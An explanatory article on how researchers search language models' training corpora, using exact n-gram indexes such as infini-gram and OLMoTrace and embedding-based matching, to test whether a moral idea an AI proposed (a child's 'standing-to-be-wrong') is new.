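# Searching AI training data for earlier statements of an apparently new moral idea

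## What it means to ask whether an AI's moral idea is new

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on an enormous collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and other text, called the training corpus. When people ask these models moral questions, an answer sometimes contains an idea that nobody in the conversation has met before. The idea may be new, or it may come from an essay in the corpus that those people never saw. One way to find out is to search the corpus for a forerunner, meaning an earlier text that states the idea or a recognisable version of it.

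### A case from bioethics

Tod Chambers, who teaches at Northwestern University's medical school, proposed a test for AI scholarship in his 2026 essay for the Hastings Bioethics Forum, *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar?* He described it as a kind of Turing test, after Alan Turing's suggestion that we judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's. To pass, an AI would have to create new knowledge in bioethics, and Chambers set two conditions for doing so. The AI must surprise scholars by breaking with established patterns, as John Cage and Ornette Coleman did in music. It must also show what the ethicist William May called "corrective vision", the ability to see that something in the world needs correcting, as opposed to solving a problem that somebody else has posed.

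Chambers's examples of real novelty were demanding: questioning the classification of deafness as a disability, bringing narrative theory into ethical analysis, and reviving casuistry (moral reasoning from particular cases). He doubted that an AI could have done any of these. He once gave a program the case of a patient who refuses a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds it named the principles in conflict and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to decide. Chambers thought the program was only applying established methods, and that an AI that could do no more would not have questioned the Tuskegee syphilis study.

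A reader asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for its opinion of the essay and posted the reply as a comment underneath. In it, Claude attempted the test on children's assent, the practice of asking a child to agree to a treatment. Claude argued that doctors honour a child's yes but override a no whenever the stakes are high enough, so assent appears to grant moral standing but never constrains anyone. Claude proposed replacing it with "standing-to-be-wrong", a formal entitlement to make mistakes that would extend in stages to more consequential ones. Doctors would judge this standing separately from clinical risk. At present they judge the two together, so more risk automatically means less say for the child. Under the proposal, a nine-year-old might have high standing on a medically trivial choice that bears on her identity, such as keeping a feeding tube visible, and low standing on a statistically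 dangerous one. Doctors would then reconcile the two judgements openly, so that any override would be visible as a loss.

The exchange is weak evidence about AI because the comment gives no model version and only a one-line account of the request, so nobody can rerun it. Claude also claimed little. Its answer on whether the proposal passed the test was "honestly, no, or not cleanly". It called the idea a recombination, named likely forerunners in the ethics of disability and of childhood, and defended only the criticism of assent as real corrective vision.

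That modest verdict does not settle whether the idea is new. A model's comment on the origins of its own idea is more output from the same model. Claude pointed to a resemblance, but nothing in the posted reply indicates that it looked anything up. Finding out whether an earlier author had already proposed a child's standing to be wrong still requires a search.

Earlier statements of a moral idea can help people judge it. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line, so the theorem is worth having whoever thought of it first. But answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, as the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Can AI do philosophy?*, and no procedure will certify that standing-to-be-wrong is correct. If the idea has a forerunner, though, it probably has critics too, and a hospital ethics committee could read thirty years of objections before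 adopting it. Earlier statements also matter to people building AI systems for philosophy. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops arguments and keeps a record of them for later inquiries. The record is meant to distinguish improvements to an argument from what its author actually argued, which requires knowing what earlier authors said.

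### Absent from the corpus, new to humanity, worked out

Asking whether an AI's moral idea is new can mean asking at least three things: whether the idea is absent from the training corpus in any wording, whether no person had stated it before, and whether the model worked it out or repeated something. People easily shift from one question to another, and the answers often differ.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes working out an idea for oneself from being the first to have it. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the same comparison four centuries earlier, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Boden calls it psychologically creative because it is surprising, valuable and new to the girl. An idea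 is historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody had it before.

American copyright law makes much the same distinction. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, O'Connor (1991), writing for the US Supreme Court, supposes that two poets, each ignorant of the other, compose identical poems. Neither poem is novel, but both are original because each poet created the work independently and with some minimal creativity, which is all that copyright requires.

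That case also shows what evidence of copying looks like. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had sued Feist, a directory publisher, and 1,309 of Feist's listings were identical to Rural's. Four of them were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist could in principle have collected the other 1,305 by going door to door, but not those four. Moral arguments rarely contain such clear evidence of copying. Two people who start from the same complaint about children's assent may well arrive at the same remedy, and the similarity does not show whether one had read the other. A shared odd phrase or peculiar example is about the closest equivalent to a planted entry.

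An idea can also be absent from a training corpus but familiar to people. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model only on English text from before 1931. They gave it a few sample programs in Python, including a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had it write the function that decodes the message. It succeeded by changing one plus sign to a minus. Python did not exist in 1930, so the solution should appear nowhere in the corpus, though any programming student could supply it today. Whether the model worked it out is a matter of degree, because the prompt contained everything except one character. Levine and colleagues think the success suggests that the model understands inverse functions, but they add that the ability is not yet notable.

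Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested a far more ambitious version of the experiment, which would test whether a model with a corpus ending in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be a spectacular case of a model working something out, but the theory would not be new to humanity.

Even with talkie, absence from the corpus needs to be checked, because some later documents got through the team's filters. An earlier, smaller version of the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one has a little about the United Nations. Excluding a whole period is difficult even for builders who try, so a reader should be slow to assume that one moral argument is missing from a corpus that nobody filtered for it.

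Finding an idea in the training data does not show that the model repeated it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answers and its training data. In one demonstration, the model solves a combinatorics problem from a mathematics competition. One step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears verbatim in the training data. The model could have calculated this step or remembered it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Just as a person who once saw that calculation in a textbook can still work it out afresh, a model whose training data includes an essay on children's right to err might reach the essay's conclusion independently.

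Even a moral idea that a model works out for itself owes something to its training data. Bentham's Bulldog expects models to pick up many human intuitions from human data, and notes that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. If a model's argument starts from such an intuition, its premise comes from the training data. Whether the model worked out the conclusion depends on whether the step from premise to conclusion came from the data too.

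Text can also be absent from the corpus and new to humanity without anyone having worked it out. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, point out that nonsense is trivially novel on their measure, because nothing like it appears in the training data. They therefore counted only correct answers when they studied mathematics and factual questions. Moral proposals have no answer key, so somebody has to judge that an idea makes sense and has a point before its novelty matters.

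A model can also repeat an idea that the user has just stated, even if the idea was never in its training corpus. Boden would hesitate to credit the girl if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas. The same hesitation applies to Claude's reply. The case of an adult refusing a low-risk, high-benefit treatment came from the essay the reader had asked about, and Claude said so. Its argument took that case and reversed the conclusion for a child. A search of the training corpus would never find this source, so an investigator also needs the full conversation.

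These distinctions limit what any search can show. If a search finds an earlier statement by a human author, the idea is in the corpus and is not new to humanity. If it finds nothing, the idea may still appear in a book that nobody digitised or in a language that the corpus barely covers. A search gives at best indirect evidence of whether the model worked the idea out.

An idea can also be new in the weaker sense that it is missing from a particular set of human answers, and some of the few figures that concern moral content directly use this sense. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people listed for a set of moral cases with those that 11 models listed. It took the 100 cases most favourable to the human side and excluded considerations that both sides had mentioned. This left 5,748 considerations from the models alone and 2,542 from the people alone,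 or about five per model per case against two. The widest gap was in practical wisdom, at 2,559 to 542. The models often raised points that the human lists lacked, but every one of those points could still be in a standard ethics textbook.

### The vocabulary of a search

A language model reads text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one, and researchers measure a corpus in tokens too. OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because the institute publishes all of the training data. Liu and colleagues put the total for its largest model at about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. More than 99 per cent of those tokens belong to the pretraining corpus, the general text from which the model learns first. The remainder comes from smaller collections for later stages of training. (Anthropic has published no such corpus for Claude, so an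 outsider who wanted to trace standing-to-be-wrong would have to search some other body of text and hope that it was similar.)

Nobody can read 3.2 billion documents, so the result depends on what the search program counts as a match. The simplest unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "Standing to be wrong" is a 4-gram. An exact-match search for it would miss an author who wrote that a child's freedom to make her own mistakes should widen as she grows, but would find a restaurant critic who wrote that the waiter had no standing to be wrong about the wine.

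To compare passages by meaning rather than wording, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a passage, designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the closest. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method to look for semantic duplicates, which are passages with the same content in different words. One pair they found consists of two short programs that turn a list of lists into a single plain list. One program keeps a pile of items still to be unpacked, and the other calls itself again on every inner list, so they do the same job with little shared wording. Anyone can check this by running both programs and comparing the results, but there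 is no such test for two passages about what adults owe to children, so somebody has to judge whether they make the same point.

Recall is the share of existing forerunners that a search finds. If ten earlier authors had proposed something like standing-to-be-wrong and a search found two of them, its recall would be 20 per cent. A search that generally performs at that level will quite often find no forerunners for an idea that is decades old. In practice, nobody has a complete list of forerunners, so the recall of a search for a particular moral idea is hard to know.

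### Four views of what a search can show

Some people would trust only exact matching, because anyone can check that two passages use the same words. Others, including Davydov and colleagues, hold that reuse includes paraphrase, so a search must compare meanings. A third group presumes an idea is new until somebody finds a forerunner, much as Boden's historical creativity holds only "so far as we know". The most sceptical expect practically every moral idea to have a forerunner, since people have been arguing about how to treat one another for thousands of years. If a search finds nothing, they conclude that it was not good enough.

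## The view that word-for-word search is the firmest test

The case for exact matching is that its results require very little trust. If a search for "standing to be wrong" turned up an old article on paediatric consent, anyone could open the article and read the sentence. Nobody would have to rely on a program to measure whether two passages mean much the same thing, or argue about how similar they must be to count as a match.

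Exact-match search can also cover the whole corpus, because an index of a training corpus includes every token of every document. Liu and colleagues note that web search engines such as Google may drop results to save time or make money. Because a phrase either occurs in the corpus or doesn't, two people who search the same index for it will also get the same count.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested whether this holds at full scale. They built SimpleTrace, a tool that takes text from a model and looks up every stretch of it in that model's training corpus. They queried it with 360 passages from 90 documents in three corpora, one of which was the roughly 6-trillion-token pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The tool found the exact text every time and returned the source document for 357 queries.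 The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents, and the tool returned ten that contained the passage. So recall is close to perfect for passages that are in the corpus word for word.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoided this by sorting the corpus in advance, using a structure that computer scientists call a suffix array. A corpus of one sentence is enough to show how it works: "the child may refuse and the doctor may insist". List every ending of the sentence, starting from each of its nine words in turn, and put the endings in alphabetical order. (The last column of the table comes into play later.)

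| Place in list | Ending | Starts at word | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the doctor may insist | 5 | refuse |
| 2 | child may refuse and the doctor may insist | 2 | the |
| 3 | doctor may insist | 7 | the |
| 4 | insist | 9 | may |
| 5 | may insist | 8 | doctor |
| 6 | may refuse and the doctor may insist | 3 | child |
| 7 | refuse and the doctor may insist | 4 | may |
| 8 | the child may refuse and the doctor may insist | 1 | (none) |
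| 9 | the doctor may insist | 6 | and |

The suffix array is the third column: 5, 2, 7, 9, 8, 3, 4, 1, 6. The computer stores only these numbers and the original sentence, because each number is the position in the sentence where it should start reading.

To find "may refuse", the program looks at the middle of the list, place 5, and reads "may insist". "May refuse" comes later in the alphabet, so the program can ignore places 1 to 5. It then checks place 7, one of the four that remain, and reads "refuse and the doctor", which comes too late. Only place 6 is left, and it begins with "may refuse". The program has read three endings out of nine. Counting is just as easy, because endings that begin alike are next to each other. Places 5 and 6 are the only ones that begin with "may", so the word occurs twice.

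A search that doesn't find a whole phrase still shows how much of it is present. "May refuse treatment" isn't in the sentence, but if it were an ending, it would fall between places 6 and 7. The longest part of the phrase that does occur, counting from its first word, must be at the start of the ending at one of those two places. The ending at place 6 starts with "may refuse" and the one at place 7 shares no opening words with the phrase, so the longest match is two words.

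Each step halves the list left to search, so doubling the corpus adds only one step. Searching the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training corpus takes about 42 steps (the base-2 logarithm of 4.6 trillion is 42.1). In practice, engineers split a corpus this large into several parts and search them in parallel. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

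### Making the index smaller

Infini-gram's fast searches require a lot of storage. It uses two bytes for each token and five more for the token's place in the sorted list, so an index of OLMo 2's training corpus takes about 32 terabytes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saves most of this space with an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists already use to search DNA.

The main part of an FM-index is the last column of the table, which lists the word before each ending. The words are jumbled (refuse, the, the, may, doctor, child, may, and), but a program can rebuild the whole sentence from them if it is also given where the text ends, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of the text. Infini-gram mini works with single bytes, roughly one per letter in English, and shrinks the column by giving common bytes shorter codes. It also stores only every 32nd number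 of the suffix array and computes the others as needed.

The program searches this index from the last word of a phrase to the first. To find "may refuse", it starts with "refuse", which begins the ending in place 7. The last column gives the word before it, which is the second "may" in that column. Repeated words come in the same order in the last column as at the start of the sorted endings, so the program goes to the second ending that begins with "may". That ending, in place 6, is "may refuse and the doctor may insist", so the phrase occurs. The number of steps depends on the length of the phrase and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

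Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 terabytes of web text this way. The index took up 20.1 terabytes, 0.44 times the size of the text and, by their estimate, 7 per cent of the space an ordinary suffix array would need. The smaller index makes some searches slower: rebuilding a 3,000-character document takes up to 4.5 seconds, while infini-gram takes milliseconds.

A bigger limitation for someone looking for a moral idea is probably that infini-gram mini, unlike infini-gram, can't efficiently find documents that contain several given phrases at once. A person tracing standing-to-be-wrong might want every document that mentions both "assent" and "mistakes". Infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive, so finding both "Standing to be wrong" at the start of a sentence and "standing to be wrong" in the middle of one takes two searches.

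### What OLMoTrace does with a whole answer

With infini-gram, the user has to choose a phrase to search for. OLMoTrace, the tool that found the calculation of 210 in a model's training data, takes a complete answer and searches for all its phrases automatically.

The program first splits the answer into tokens. For each token, it finds the longest run of text that starts there and appears in the training data. The trick with the two neighbours lets it do this with a single search. The program then throws away any run that lies inside a longer one. It also doesn't let a run continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

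Second, the program keeps only the rarest runs, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It scores each run by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the corpus, so long runs and runs with unusual words get low scores, and it keeps the lowest. Third, it fetches up to ten documents for each run it keeps, picking ten at random if there are more. Fourth, it merges overlapping runs into one highlight and groups extracts from the same document.

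Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives a document a higher score for sharing words with a query, especially rare words. Here, the query is the user's question and the model's answer combined.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work internally, illustrates the process with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Each match ends where the shared wording ends, even in the middle of a thought.

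Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations. The answers averaged 458 tokens and the searches averaged 4.46 seconds. Nearly all the work is reading from disk. The index has 12 parts, and for every token of the answer, the search must halve the search range about 40 times in each part. Each halving takes two disk reads, for a total of about 960 reads per token.

They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The top document for each answer averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63 per cent of the top documents scored at least 2. In an earlier round with other settings, a human expert's ratings mostly agreed with the model's (correlation 0.73). These scores are respectable for a tool that looks only at wording, but they measure topic, so an article that defends the usual practice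 on children's assent could score 3 without containing any trace of Claude's proposal.

OLMoTrace's filters suit a tool that has to show people something interesting within a few seconds, but they are a serious problem for anyone using it to decide whether an idea is new. For an answer of 458 tokens, OLMoTrace keeps 23 runs. "Standing to be wrong" consists of four common words, so longer runs, or runs containing an unusual name, could easily displace it. A phrase that isn't highlighted may still be in the corpus, which can be checked by searching for it directly in an infini-gram index.

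A highlight can also cover text that no single document contains in full. Barmina and colleagues rebuilt OLMoTrace from its published description, because the Allen Institute has released only part of the code, and they point out that merging overlapping runs can cause this error. Suppose one document has "a child has standing to be" and another has "standing to be wrong about the wine". The merged highlight would be "a child has standing to be wrong about the wine". Their version, SimpleTrace, merges two runs only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

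The Allen Institute has gradually extended OLMoTrace, but only to its own models. HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists three models at the April 2025 launch: two sizes of OLMo 2 and a smaller model called OLMoE. In a November 2025 statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the institute announced that the tool also worked with Olmo 3. Data Phoenix, a website that covers AI, reported in December that it worked with the Olmo 3.1 models too. OLMoTrace does not cover Claude, GPT or Gemini, because a tool of this kind needs the full training corpus.

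### Exact matching on moral answers

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral reasoning. They had OLMo 2 judge whether actions in a large set of moral cases were permissible and explain why. In the 26,382 English answers they traced, about 3.1 per cent of the tokens were in runs that matched the training data word for word. Of these tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap. The researchers conclude that the model abstracts from its training data and seldom reproduces it.

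The first half of that conclusion goes further than the method can support. The search kept only the rarest runs, as OLMoTrace does, so 3.1 per cent isn't the total overlap. The low share in the decision is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verdict of permissible or not permissible takes very few tokens. Most importantly, a model that paraphrased a single essay from beginning to end would also show little verbatim overlap. The result is good evidence against wholesale copying of sentences, but it doesn't show whether the arguments were new.

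Some of the matches repeat wording from the question the model had to answer, and others are stock phrases such as "Step 1:" or the names of ethical theories. The page that came up most often was a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, followed by an online debate about utilitarianism. A Christian pastor's blog was also near the top. Farid and colleagues repeat the caution that such matches don't show what caused an answer. Anyone using this method to look for the source of a moral argument would first have to read a lot of irrelevant material.

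### Measuring novelty by counting new n-grams

Researchers have also used exact matching to measure how new a model's text is. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, define n-novelty as the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the training corpus. In their example, which uses single letters, the corpus contains only the words "hello" and "world", and the new text is "lloyd". One of the five letters is new (the y), as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four letters. Longer runs are harder to find in a corpus, so n-novelty rises with n.

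Merrill and colleagues' search program, Rusty-DAWG, turns the corpus into a network of states and follows one link for each token it reads, so the search time per token doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Its index takes 29 bytes per token, compared with seven for infini-gram. They used the program to check text generated by Pythia, an older family of open models, against its training corpus of 334 billion tokens. For comparison, they also checked Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the corpus was complete.

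The largest Pythia model was less novel than the human writers in runs of more than four tokens. For example, 93 per cent of its 10-grams were new, compared with 98 per cent of the human ones. The model was more novel in very short runs, such as pairs of tokens, of which 8 per cent were new, compared with 5 per cent for the human writers. Novelty was lower in larger models, and also when a model's settings made it keep more closely to the most likely next words.

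Much of the copied text had little to do with ideas. One run of 64 tokens came from the opening of a standard software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the corpus. Barmina and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. When their models wrote with no prompt or a single common word, most of what they reproduced was licences, code and templates. When the models continued an ordinary sentence, the longest run they shared with the corpus averaged only 13 to 18 tokens.

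The human figure is more useful for checking a moral idea. If 98 per cent of the 10-grams in ordinary posts and papers are new, people constantly produce new wording, usually for old ideas. An ethicist who explains the standard objection to paternalism in her own words will write very few ten-token runs that have appeared before. We should therefore expect a search for matches of that length to find nothing even when the idea is familiar.

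Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether new n-grams are associated with creativity. Twenty-six professional writers closely read passages of fiction by people and by AI models and made 8,618 judgements of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and it made sense both on its own and in context. The researchers then used infini-gram to estimate how unusual each expression's wording was.

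Unusual wording was only loosely associated with creativity. In about 91 per cent of judgements on the most unusually worded quarter of expressions, the writers did not call the expression creative. But they found only about 7 per cent of all expressions original, so a low rate was likely in any group. Creative expressions with ordinary wording matter more here, and about a quarter of the creative expressions had wording that was less unusual than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its foreboding in that passage. In text by OLMo models, more unusual wording also tended to fit its context worse, a pattern not found in human text.

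These were judgements about phrases in stories, but a moral argument can be original even if every sentence in it is plain. If anything, that should make n-gram novelty a worse guide to moral ideas than to fiction. Claude's criticism of assent uses only ordinary words. The way its claims fit together might be original, but n-grams don't measure that.

### When the words change and the idea stays

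Because Claude's label is newly coined, it may match nothing in a corpus even if the idea behind it is common. An exact search for the hyphenated form will also miss the same four words written with spaces. An investigator could try both spellings and every other wording that came to mind, but would still miss any phrasing they hadn't thought of.

In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in computer code, where it is easy to change names and leave everything else alone. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, disguised them by renaming, and then tried to trace them to their sources. Any word longer than three letters that appeared more than twice had a one-in-five chance of being replaced with a random string throughout the fragment. They scored each method by how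 near the top of its results the true source came, with 100 for a source that is always first and 50 for one that is always second.

On fragments of seven tokens, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 points and the researchers' own method scored 10.5. On fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines of code, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and their method scored 89.6. Their method uses embeddings to pick 100 candidates and then compares many small pieces of text, so it doesn't depend on one long unbroken match.

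The reversal happens because longer fragments contain more names. A seven-token fragment contains about two, and often neither has changed. A 60-token fragment contains about 16, and every renamed one breaks the match. The short runs that remain also appear in many other programs, so the true source no longer stands out. OLMoTrace still improved as the fragments got longer, reaching 67.3 at 480 tokens, but it never caught up with the rival method. The comparison may slightly favor the rival method, whose figures come from tests that disguised only half of the fragments. But in a separate test, heavier renaming lowered that method's score by only a few points, so this can't explain a gap of 45.

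Renaming is also a small change, because it leaves the order of the steps and every other word intact. A philosopher who restates another's argument usually changes the examples, the order and nearly all the sentences. Exact matching should therefore do worse on moral arguments than it did on code, but nobody appears to have measured how much worse.

Small changes matter in prose too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes tests of OLMo 2 on 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from its training data. The chance that the model would reproduce a passage almost word for word was often much higher than the chance that it would reproduce it exactly. These are passages that the model had evidently memorised, and a search for the complete passage would have missed the altered copies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness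 in their own search for exam questions that had leaked into web text, which may overlook questions with minor differences in wording. (Some newer search programs tolerate substituted words, but they give up part of the certainty that made exact matching attractive.)

A match is much stronger evidence than a missing match, but someone still has to read the matching text. Xu and colleagues found that between 1 and 3.1 per cent of the exam questions they had flagged as leaked were false alarms, depending on the corpus. One was "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in a string of unrelated sentences. In a search for the phrase "standing to be wrong", a restaurant critic's remark that a waiter has no standing to be wrong about the wine would be the same kind of false alarm.

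A single older article arguing for a child's standing to be wrong would refute the claim of novelty, even if people disagreed about embeddings or similarity scores. But failing to find a match shows only that this wording isn't in the corpus searched.

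## The view that a search must compare meanings

A philosopher who restates a colleague's argument in new words has not had a new idea, and most people would judge a language model the same way. Davydov and colleagues base their method on this judgement, counting an output as novel only if nothing in the corpus means the same thing.

A computer can look up a phrase but not a meaning, so it has to compare something measurable in place of meaning. How well that measure represents meaning limits how good the search can be.

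### Letting the words vary

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches partly by meaning. It looks for a phrase with its words in order, but accepts other words of similar meaning, which it identifies using word vectors (embeddings of single words). A search for "olympics gold medalist" in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text with 1.4 trillion tokens, also finds "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist".

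To score a phrase, the program compares it with the query word by word. If c is the cosine similarity of each pair of words, the score is 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − c) − 1)), where β is 10,000. For example, when the program compares "gold medal" with "bronze medals", "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, so β^(1 − c) is 10,000^0.37, or about 30. "Medal" and "medals" have a similarity of 0.85, which gives 10,000^0.15, or about 4. The expression inside the logarithm is therefore about 1 + 29 + 3 = 33. The logarithm of 33 to the base 10,000 is 0.38, so the score is 0.62. The least similar pair largely determines the score, but the other pairs still have some effect. An earlier version of the program used only the least similar pair, so it gave "gold medal" and "gold medals" the same score against "silver medal".

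The program also allows extra or missing words, with only a small penalty for words like "the" that carry little information. An exact search of FineWeb-Edu for "importance of the machine learning" would find 103 matches but miss all 12,662 occurrences of "importance of machine learning".

Allowing so many variations could make the search impractically slow, because each word of the query multiplies the number of phrases to look up. Yoneda and colleagues limit that number by checking the corpus as they build the phrases. For "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that the corpus lacks. It extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", drops the pairs that never occur, and then does the same for "medal". With this method and two related shortcuts, each extra query word multiplies the number of lookups by about 2.3, rather than 5.2. Ten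 extra words would therefore multiply it by about 4,000, rather than about 14 million. Half of the test searches on the 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 90 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took less than 280. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text.

Yoneda and colleagues checked whether 2,564 questions from seven tests of AI models had leaked into FineWeb-Edu. They cut each question into overlapping runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80 per cent of the runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching added 36. They read all 36 and judged 29 to be real leaks. Eighteen were the same question with small edits, such as an added comma. The other 11 had different numbers. For example, one test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and a web page asks the same question with 139 and 19.

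The looser search found about a tenth more than exact matching did. The program can recognise only the mildest paraphrases, so this result doesn't show that paraphrases are rare. It compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it accepts queries of at most 12 tokens. A search for "standing to be wrong" might well find "right to be wrong", but it is unlikely to find a statement that a child's freedom to make her own mistakes should increase as she grows.

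Word vectors also handle negation badly. This is a serious weakness when comparing moral claims, because a claim and its denial can differ by one short word, as in "doctors may override a child's refusal" and "doctors may not override a child's refusal". In a French corpus, a search for "je mange de la viande" (I eat meat) gave "ne mange de la viande" (does not eat meat) a score of 69.7 per cent, but gave "je consomme de la viande" (I consume meat), which means almost the same as the query, only 63.2 per cent. The denial would count as a match under the 0.6 cut-off that the researchers used for the English test questions.

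### Comparing whole passages

Comparing embeddings of whole passages doesn't require their words to match. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show the advantage with a small test in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They wrote 46 short profiles of invented people and asked questions such as who likes apples. Then they replaced the names of the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, the word-counting formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, fell by more than 89 per cent, while that of an embedding model called Qwen3 fell by 38.9 per cent.

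Davydov and colleagues applied embeddings to the complete pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open-data models (models whose training corpus anyone can download and search). They tested versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They defined an output's novelty as its distance from the nearest document in the corpus, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

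They cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, or nearly 400 English words, because their embedding program can't process much more at once. Neighbouring chunks share 50 tokens, so that a sentence on a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one of them. The program turns each chunk into a single vector. It then does the same for a text the model has written, and retrieves the 100 chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to that text's vector.

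A second program, ColBERTv2, examines those 100 chunks more closely. The researchers cut the model's text and the candidate chunks into fragments of 50 to 500 tokens. ColBERTv2 gives every token its own vector. For each token in the model's fragment, it finds the most similar token in the candidate, then combines these similarities into one score. If the model wrote "a child may err" and the candidate said "young people are entitled to make mistakes", "child" could pair with "people" and "err" with "mistakes". The highest score among the candidates becomes the fragment's raw score.

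Raw scores are hard to interpret because they vary with a text's length and subject, even for human writing that is certainly not in the corpus. The last step therefore divides each score by the median score for human text of the same kind that was left out of the corpus. A result of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the corpus as that human text is. A higher result means it is closer, and so less novel.

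For open-ended writing, the human texts were 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of one of these texts, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more. When they wrote without an opening to continue, they stayed closer to the corpus, especially in short fragments. Among correct answers, solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Davydov and colleagues attribute this to there being few ways to write out a correct calculation. A moral argument can go in many directions, so it would probably behave more like the TruthfulQA answers, but Davydov and colleagues didn't test any moral arguments.

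The larger SmolLM2 models were less novel than the smaller ones, in line with what Merrill and colleagues found by counting n-grams. Davydov and colleagues' scores also showed resemblance to the training data over much longer stretches than the n-gram counts had suggested. They conclude that models draw on their training data over these longer stretches, but that is too strong, because a model's output and a web page can resemble each other over 300 tokens when both explain how vaccines work.

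Their most surprising result is that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models' output more novel. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned model apologised and said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This answer scored 0.52, far more novel than the human baseline, although chatbots often say the same thing. The researchers note that such answers come from the tuning itself. The index covered only the pretraining corpus, so some of the apparent novelty is repetition of text that they never searched.

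### The size of the index

The vectors needed to compare meanings can take less storage than infini-gram's index. The 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training corpus make roughly 9 billion chunks of 512 tokens (10 billion if neighbouring chunks share 50). According to Weller and colleagues, embedding models based on language models normally produce vectors with at least 384 dimensions, or numbers per vector. At two bytes per number, each chunk's vector takes 768 bytes, and 9 billion of them take about 7 terabytes. That is less than a quarter of the 32 terabytes that infini-gram needs for the same corpus, though the 7 terabytes don't include the text itself. With 4,096 numbers per chunk, about the most that researchers use, the total would be 74 terabytes.

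Computing the vectors takes most of the processing time. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 hours of processing on H100s, Nvidia chips built for AI work, and published about 20 terabytes of chunks and index files so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work. Once the index was built, all their TruthfulQA results took about an hour and a half of H100 time.

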